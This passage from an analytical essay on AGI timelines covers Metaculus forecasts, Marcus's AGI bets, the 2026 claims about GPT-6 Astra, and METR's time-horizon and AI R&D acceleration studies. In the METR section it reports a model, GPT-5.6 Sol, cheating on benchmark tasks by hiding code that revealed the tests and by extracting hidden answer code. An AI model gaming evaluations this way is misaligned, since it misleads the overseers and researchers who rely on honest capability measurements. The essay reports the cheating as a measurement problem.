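The stronger question opened in August 2020. As of March 2026, its criteria were harder to meet and included a physical task, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

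| Requirement, again for one unified system | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | GPT-4.5's five-minute test in text alone | Unproven |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions | No demonstration had settled the matter by late October 2026 | Unmet |
| Average at least 90% on MMLU | OpenAI's o1 averaged above 90% in 2024 | Met |
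| Solve at least 90% of interview-level APPS problems at the first attempt | Developers moved to other coding tests | Unproven |

"Adversarial" means that the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans and to try to expose the machine. Two hours of such questioning is a very different test from five minutes of chat. A model would have to remember what it had claimed about its life, react to photographs and recordings, and avoid giving itself away by being too good at anything.

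The Ferrari is a detailed model kit of a 1979 Formula One car. The AI can use any suitable robot, and one successful assembly is enough, but it has to handle many small parts in the right order. It must also be "unified", meaning that the same system can report its progress and name the parts as it works. Assembling the car is the only requirement in either question that a system confined to a computer couldn't meet, however capable it was. The dishwashing condition in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet raised the same problem.

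The MMLU requirement used to be stricter. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a play-money copy of the question, also includes a minimum of 75% in every subject. Because MMLU's virology answers contain so many errors, that rule might have blocked a system for reasons unrelated to its ability. Dropping it was sensible but made the question slightly easier, so the medians before and after the change are forecasts of slightly different events.

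### How the dates moved

The 2025 date comes from Li's market, which recorded a Metaculus median of 18 October 2025 on the day he created it, probably in spring 2023. *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, posted on 24 March 2023, put the weaker milestone a little over two years away, and by July The Decoder was reporting a date of January 2026.

Later readings come from copies of two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and from another copy of the first question that names its author, Anthony (2020). The reading marked "probably 2024" is undated, but it probably predates December 2024 because fewer people had forecast by then.

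| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably spring 2023 | 18 October 2025 | About 2033 | Li, *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* |
| By July 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| Probably 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | Metaculus |
| December 2024 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
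| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The median forecast date of 18 October 2025 passed without a resolution. For most of this period, the crowd kept predicting that weakly general AI was about two years away. This looks like the habit Alexander suspected among AI researchers of choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable.

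It isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Suppose forecasters in March 2023 thought the question had the same 24% chance of resolving in each year. Their median resolution date would have been two and a half years away. If those years passed without a resolution and nothing else changed, their median would still be two and a half years away. They would also have given a 37% chance that the question would remain unresolved in late October 2026, as it has, so a miss of that kind is unremarkable.

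But a constant yearly chance can't explain the whole pattern. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median moved fourteen months later in less than ten months, so forecasters had become more pessimistic about the question even as models improved. They may have started to notice how little interest anyone had in running the tests. Then, between June and October, the median moved almost ten months earlier, and the stronger question's median moved by more than two years. Astra's release, the Navier–Stokes announcement and the Montezuma video all fell in that interval, so it's hard to say which mattered most.

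The stronger question's median was much steadier, staying between mid-2032 and mid-2033 in nearly every reading from 2023 to June 2026. On average, then, forecasters had expected about as much progress as they saw from new models in those three years.

In the October reading, the middle half of the Metaculus forecasts for weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The first date was already a month in the past. That is possible because the question resolves to the day when developers or others first publicly describe the winning system, even if the judges accept it later. Taken at face value, the crowd thought there was about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already appeared. Some of that probability may come from people who hadn't revisited old forecasts.

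### Did the crowd overreact?

One reason to think forecasters overreacted is that they could read the criteria. They knew about the game, the SAT rule and the need for a single system, and they had to account for the chance that nobody would bother with the tests. When the median fell in April 2022, a commenter under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) described the four tasks as "already almost solved". More than four years later, nobody has shown one system solving all of them. If forecasters moved their dates because they thought the tasks were nearly done, they misjudged either the tasks or the rules.

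The crowd's record also makes any single move look less meaningful. Another commenter there noted that the forecast had been as early as 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 in October 2021. The stronger question swung even faster, from a median of June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September. It's hard to think of anything in AI during those two months that would justify a seven-year delay. If the median can move that much for no clear reason, it will sometimes drop by ten years in a way that looks like a response to the news.

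The missed date, however, was forecast in 2023. The spring 2022 medians were 2033 and then 2029, and neither year has arrived. In October 2026 the crowd thought both were too late. By that view, the people who updated in 2022 moved in the right direction but not far enough, and those who moved to 2025 after GPT-4 went too far. Current opinion is only a guide, and it could easily change again.

In 2022, some individual forecasters brought their dates forward by several years. One had predicted 2034 for the weaker question when the crowd predicted 2042, and moved to 2026 after DeepMind's Gato combined language and games in one system. That year is nearly over, and developers have built other general systems but haven't put them through the set of tests the question requires.

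### What an odd set of tests can show

The other reading is that an AI that could pass fairly might have existed for some time, and that the question is still open because of how it was written. Companies have no commercial reason to make an AI explore 24 rooms of a 1984 game, and the contest that inspired the Turing-test criterion no longer exists. A laboratory would also have to give up useful training data to satisfy the SAT rule.

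A calculation with invented figures shows how much the chance of testing matters. One forecaster gives a 60% chance that a capable system will exist by the end of 2026, and another gives 20%. If somebody always tests a capable system at once, an unresolved question favours the second forecaster by two to one, because 80% is twice 40%. If a capable system has only a one-in-four chance of being tested in time, the first forecaster should expect a 15% chance of resolution and the second 5%. The chances of no resolution are then 85% and 95%, a ratio of about 1.1, so an unresolved question is almost no evidence about which of them understood AI better.

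This doesn't much help people who think the 2022 updates were right, either. They would have to argue that a system would pass if someone tried, which replaces the written criteria with their own judgement. Li's market shows the problem with relying on judgement. He planned to resolve it according to whether he and a majority of industry experts thought weak AGI had arrived, and commenters soon objected that people who sell AI have a reason to exaggerate. Li expected weak AGI by the end of 2025 but bet against his own market because he doubted that experts would agree.

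Passing every test in the weaker question would prove less than the question's title suggests, because none of the tests involves a long piece of work with unclear goals, and the exam questions take a few minutes each. The stronger question could instead understate an AI's abilities, since an AI that did most office work would still fail if it couldn't build the model car.

It's also doubtful that all the forecasters have these criteria in mind. Metaculus separately asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and in October 2026 the median answer was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the "first general AI system". In October 2025 the gap was about three years. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the one on superintelligence. A forecaster could also believe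 that superintelligence will arrive before anyone has a robot build a model Ferrari. But it seems more likely that many people answer each question from a general sense of how close AI is, without checking the detailed criteria.

Three judges may end up deciding how accurate the crowd's forecasts were. If a dispute over Astra went to a vote and two of them accepted the system, the resolution date would be in September 2026, when the public first learned what it could do. The 2023 median of October 2025 would then have been less than a year too early, and the 2022 median of 2029 more than two years too late. If the judges rejected Astra because of a game guide or old SAT papers, both questions would stay open and the crowd's 2023 forecast would look worse each year, even though the system's abilities would be the same.

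## Gary Marcus's 2022 challenge and the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

In spring 2022, someone working with Metaculus asked Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University to suggest tests of AGI. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded an AI company and sold it to Uber, is one of the best-known critics of the idea that ever larger neural networks will lead to AGI. He soon used the tests for a bet as well. At the end of May, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*.

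Marcus's main objection was that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge amounts of data, works well on common cases but poorly on rare ones, for which there is little data. A system that handles the common cases can therefore look almost finished when it isn't. His example was a Tesla that had recently driven itself into a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport. He thought deep learning was decent at recognising objects but much weaker at planning, reading and understanding language. He had hardly needed to change his chart of its abilities in about five years.

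Marcus argued that AGI would need several techniques besides deep learning, and that seven years "might well not be enough" to invent them, combine them and get them out of the laboratory. He didn't claim that AGI was impossible or that deep learning was useless. He also thought developers lacked a good way to find and fix faults in such a complicated system, since they could do little about a neural network's mistakes except add data or layers and try again. Someone with Cotra's 2040 median could have agreed with most of this and also bet against Musk.

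For the bet, Marcus defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Musk would win if AI could pass at least three of five tests in 2029. A few days later, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reported that other people had joined in and raised the stake to half a million dollars. Musk didn't reply, so the bet was never made.

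### Grading the five tests

The tests still run until 2029, but much has happened since Marcus wrote them.

| Test | Done at least once? | Done reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain its characters, conflicts and motives | Plausible | Not shown |
| Read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Very probably | Not shown |
| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not shown | Not shown |
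| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Plausible | Not shown |
| Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | Yes, for some proofs | Not shown |

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-wrote, provides some of the best evidence on the film and the novel. It divides human cognition into ten areas, each worth ten points, and scores AI systems with tasks adapted from psychological tests. GPT-5 got all ten points for reading and writing, compared with GPT-4's six, but only four for retrieving stored knowledge, an area that includes avoiding hallucinations (invented facts). A model that usually explains a character's motives correctly but sometimes makes up a scene would fail Marcus's test, because he asked for reliable answers. Famous novels are also a poor test, since the model's training data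 probably includes reviews and study guides.

Films are harder. GPT-5 scored four out of ten for vision, six for hearing and four for working memory, which includes answering basic questions about a long video. Newer models are probably better, so one may well have explained a whole film correctly by late 2026, but a single success would be weak evidence of reliability.

Cooking is the only physical test of the five. Barnett and Besiroglu's condition about a dishwashing robot was still unmet in 2025, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen should be harder. The robot has to find its way around, handle heat and knives, and notice when something is going wrong. Marcus had argued that a household robot needs much more general intelligence than a self-driving car, because homes vary more than roads do. But AI would have had to pass only three of the five tests for Musk to win, so he could have won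 without any robot.

The coding test is hard to judge because it requires "bug-free" code. Running a program can reveal bugs but can't easily prove that none remain. The computer-checked Riemann proof is a partial exception, but an expert guided that work, and the goal was an exact mathematical statement. A non-expert who describes an app in ordinary language gives the AI a much vaguer goal, and no checker can confirm that the result is what the person wanted.

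AI has made the clearest progress on converting proofs into checkable form. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to convert its Navier–Stokes proof, which a more capable internal model had found. Shortly before Astra's release, Davis had said that this kind of translation did not seem close to being solved. Marcus quotes Davis's reasoning in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had spent two years leading a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Davis reasoned that if an AI could do the job alone, it would already have done so.

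Davis now looks too pessimistic, but the test as written hasn't been met. OpenAI chose which proof to translate, while the test covers "arbitrary" proofs, including those in old papers that skip steps and rely on results nobody has yet put into a form a computer can check.

An early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also shows forecasts for related questions. The crowd gave AI a 99% chance of passing the novel test before 2030, a 90% chance on proofs, and a 96% chance of achieving more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks. If those forecasts were right, Musk turned down a bet he would probably have won. However, in June 2024 Marcus added a note to his letter saying that a single system must pass all three tests. That requirement probably matters less now that one model can read, write code and translate proofs.

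### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus found an opponent on 30 December 2024 in Miles Brundage, who had recently left an AI policy job at OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth taking.

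Ordinary adults could do four of the tasks: follow a new film and know when to laugh, understand a new novel, write an accurate newspaper-quality obituary, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Writing legal briefs without invented cases and passing the 10,000-line coding test require professional skill. The last four are at the limit of human ability: producing Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help, and passing the test on proofs.

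They left out cooking, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They also made the proof test easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI now has to convert all 20 papers, but the judges will choose papers that rely mostly on results already in libraries of checked mathematics.

The judges can accept a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, provided it could be done with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This rule avoids the main problem with the Metaculus questions.

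The bet is still open. Before Astra came out, Marcus wrote that he would be surprised if it managed even five of the tasks. On the day of its release, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. His assessment sounds harsh for tasks like the obituary, and it may reflect a lack of formal attempts, which the judges are supposed to disregard.

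Brundage can miss only two of the ten tasks and still win. If AI can't write prize-winning books or screenplays, it must complete all the other eight, including a Nobel-quality discovery. The Riemann proof is an obvious candidate for that discovery, but the judges would have to count mathematics as science and decide that Levent Alpöge's guidance amounted to "little or no human involvement". In early 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that was before the mathematical results of 2026.

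Marcus could win the bet even if AGI has arrived. As a commenter under the bet pointed out, few people can write a Pulitzer-quality book or make a Nobel-quality discovery, so an AI could match most people at everything and still complete fewer than eight of the tasks.

### Two scores on the same test

The strongest evidence that Astra can learn something new, as the video-game task requires, comes from ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released this set of small turn-based games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best AI models scored around 1% until that summer.

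ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, which the model plays through a long series of separate requests. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

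Results at different reasoning settings suggest that memory accounts for most of the gap. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize let it do. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the setting labelled "none".

Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the people who set the human baseline remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to how they played. With that adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people.

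Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave a score of 98.6%, which later became 99.9%. It also reports that two Stanford researchers attributed such changes to rerunning tests in search of the best score. This change probably has a simpler explanation, because ARC Prize lists 98.6% for the maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% for the "high" setting. OpenAI did publicise the best of six results, but the others were nearly as good.

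ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of real life. Chollet was more dismissive of language models in 2024, when he called them a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He has reportedly shortened his AGI forecast since then, but without a clear record of the old and new dates, we can't tell by how much.

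### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced Astra to reporters on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Earlier that year he had said he was "70 to 80%" of the way there. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that by AGI he then meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though with uneven skill.

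Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts two earlier declarations. One came in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang said AI could already do this, and added that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep its value (Fortune, 2026). In September he gave no definition of AGI.

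Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial reason to say so. Huang does, because OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. That is a reason to look for better evidence than his word, though it doesn't make him wrong. Marcus's more substantial objection, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) summarises it, was that good benchmark results don't show general ability and that Astra falls short of the usual definitions of AGI. Those definitions differ a great deal.

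| What counts as AGI | Source | Astra's status |
|---|---|---|
| Building a $1 billion company, even briefly | Huang, March 2026 | No such company shown |
| Doing almost any intellectual task on a computer, with uneven skill | Brockman, earlier in 2026 | Brockman says AGI is here |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Not shown |
| Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | ARC Prize | ARC Prize doesn't claim it |
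| Matching a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition | Hendrycks and colleagues | Unclear; GPT-5 scored 57% |

Under the last definition, only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, so its apparent progress depends heavily on what people choose to measure. Someone who thinks of intelligence as solving hard problems will be impressed by the mathematics score, but an employer may care more about memory, because an assistant that can't remember last week's corrections has to be given them again.

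Giving every area the same weight is also a judgement. A model that got full marks in everything except storing memories would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it couldn't learn a job over several months as a new employee does. This weakness seems to have persisted in Astra. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, points out that Astra lost what it had learned while playing ARC-AGI-3 when the run ended. Forrester still calls Astra AGI, but uses its own, looser definition.

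Other researchers were sceptical too. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting it was "sort of" here. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI. He gave the example of asking GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his music playlists between services. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

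Halperin also looks at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. He expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to raise them by about a point, so they should rise sharply if investors expect AI to transform the economy. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but they changed little when Astra was released. This suggests that investors didn't expect Astra to cause explosive growth, and so didn't see it as TAI, but they could still have thought it met some definition of AGI.

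### What Marcus got right, and who changed the criteria

Marcus underestimated what deep learning could achieve in reading and mathematics. In a 2022 exchange, Scott Alexander pointed out that new versions of GPT soon fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that the models still had no internal model of the world and had only seen more examples of how people use words. If he was right, it's hard to explain how Astra could learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

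Marcus instead sees Astra as a vindication. ARC Prize found that while playing, the model developed a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules and its plans. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of this kind. He was probably right about their value, but in 2022 he also expected AGI to require techniques beyond deep learning. OpenAI hasn't explained in detail how Astra works. If the notation came from further training of a neural network, deep learning went further than he expected. He has a stronger case if OpenAI added a separate symbolic component.

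Marcus's warnings about reliability have held up better. OpenAI reported that Astra hallucinated in 4.2% of cases in the company's own tests, while Live Science cites a rate of 51% from the independent firm Artificial Analysis. The tests differ, so the rates can't be compared directly, but neither is evidence that the problem is solved. Since January 2025 Marcus has also argued that AI advances fastest in fields with checkable answers and endless practice problems. That explains the pattern of progress in 2026 fairly well, and it means a breakthrough in mathematics is weaker evidence that AI can cook or run a business than it might seem.

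Marcus's specific objection to Musk's date won't be decided until 2029. Musk's later forecasts were bolder, and at least one was clearly wrong. In 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered another bet, which he would have won easily, but Musk again didn't take it. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* reports that by January 2026 Musk had moved the date to the end of that year or the next.

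Forrester accuses Marcus of changing his criteria for AGI. Marcus helped write a 2025 definition based on a well-educated adult, then answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, some of which almost no adult could do. The criticism is fair for the hardest tasks. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on the list twenty months before Astra appeared, and they made it easier in one respect by removing cooking. The 2025 definition leaves out physical skills too, so a system could score 100% on it and still fail one of the tests he offered Musk.

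The people announcing AGI have changed their criteria more freely. Huang first used a billion-dollar company as his test and later gave no test. Brockman's standard, that AI can do almost any computer task, though unevenly, is easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had complained about this earlier in 2026 in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that such claims substitute benchmark scores for the flexibility that AGI used to mean. The best evidence on whether AI meets the charter's standard would come from watching AI systems do paid work from start to finish and counting how often a person has to step in.

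## The length of tasks that AI agents can finish

Few companies publish records like that. The nearest public substitute comes from METR, the non-profit where Cotra now works. It gives AI agents self-contained software tasks and measures how long a task can get before they fail half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), so nobody who changed a timeline in 2022 could have used it or picked it to suit their case. That makes it a more independent check on the updates than MATH or the IMO.

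### How METR builds a time horizon

To find out how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable timings, it relies on estimates.

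An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the probability that the agent completes a task of length *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the probability of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. *k* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

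A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

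METR's human testers also start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would. An employee who already knows the project may need much less than two hours for a task that METR rates at two hours.

### From 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of older models (METR, 2026). The first three rows below come from that release. The last three come from METR's later data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports it.

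| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

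The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to twelve hours for Opus 4.6, an increase of about 206 times, or 7.7 doublings. The two models came out 35 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 4.5 months. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months over the whole period from 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, the horizon would have doubled only five times between the two models, and the best model of February 2026 would have had a horizon of 112 minutes.

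This comparison mixes figures from before and after a correction. On 3 March 2026 METR fixed an error in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The GPT-4 figure is from January, before the correction. Even if the correction changed that figure by as much as a fifth, the doubling time would still be between 4.4 and 4.7 months.

Two other uncertainties matter more. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone is consistent with doubling times from 3.5 to 5.4 months. The choice of tasks also matters, since METR had put the same version of GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes with the smaller set, which would give a doubling time of five months. METR's own trend line since 2023, which uses all the leading models, not just the first and last, has a doubling time of about 129 days, or a little over four months.

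The length of tasks that AI agents can finish grew faster than METR first reported, and the growth seems to have sped up after 2022. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined and attributed it to reasoning models. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not foresee these models. Someone who shortened their timeline in 2022 because of Chinchilla and PaLM was right about the direction, but partly because of a method that neither paper described.

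### Where the measurement runs out

The chart of these horizons has become one of the most widely shared in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that reading. Nearly all its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a program can check. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed widely. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and they did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests were used.

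The tasks are also too short for the newest models. Only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, so METR treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. The figure for Mythos Preview in METR's data file is 17.4 hours, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include half that or three times as much.

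Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

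METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or some 20 months of progress at the recent pace. The 71-hour figure may be too high because it excludes the runs in which the model cheated. A model may cheat most on the tasks it can't do honestly, so excluding those runs would discard many likely failures. The 11.3-hour figure could equally be too low if the model sometimes cheated on tasks it could have solved.

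METR added no time horizons to its public page between May and early September. Researchers who want a figure for a newer model have to infer one from other benchmarks, which is risky. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's internal benchmark index to guess a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos. That was more than twice METR's later central estimate, though within its range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 20 November 2026) presented new tests of public models and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

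### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra used METR's measure for one of her predictions. The best model then, Opus 4.5, scored about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She wasn't sure whether the faster recent pace would last, so she set her median above that, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

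In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, already half her median for December. By March she had written on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast was much too low, and that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, she was persuaded because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Agents had also done work that would have taken a person weeks or months, writing a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run).

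Her January median required task length to double about every six months. Her new guess required a doubling every three and a half months, since the 4.5-month pace would reach only a little over 60 hours by December. She was therefore expecting further acceleration as well as correcting her earlier caution. Neither forecast can be scored on METR's existing tasks, and in March she already doubted that her colleagues could make enough long ones.

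Cotra also questioned whether very long tasks are hard in the same way as short ones. Splitting an hour of debugging between several people would not work, because each step depends on the one before. A month of software work is easier to divide, and a year's work almost always consists of smaller projects. If an agent could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of agents might keep a project of any size going by writing good instructions for one another. Cotra thought this would only partly work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly could take two months. Even partial success, though, means horizons could start growing very quickly once they pass a few weeks, without the agents becoming much better at any single step.

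### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

During 2026, METR became more interested in whether AI was speeding up AI research. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 with this in mind on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Tests like these can show a model's abilities but not how fast a company's research is progressing.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They examined the company's records of benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, staff numbers, and how much the company used AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

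The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, also uses other evidence.

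Outsiders couldn't have found this from released models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and was ordinary before and after.

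The estimate is sensitive to the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with different methods, and 1.4 when it included models from every developer. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

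METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present speed-up but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though it's hard to know what people mean by such a figure.

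Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him accepting that the removal makes METR's work harder to check. He may be right about the danger, but the public still has to take the most important part of the argument on trust.

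### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling the workforce

A company that improves its models twice as fast must have made its researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, though she hadn't worked on METR's investigation or seen the full report.

Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute, which grows through larger training runs and better software. Suppose total growth doubles while training runs keep growing at the old rate. If the two normally contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast as before. If software normally contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

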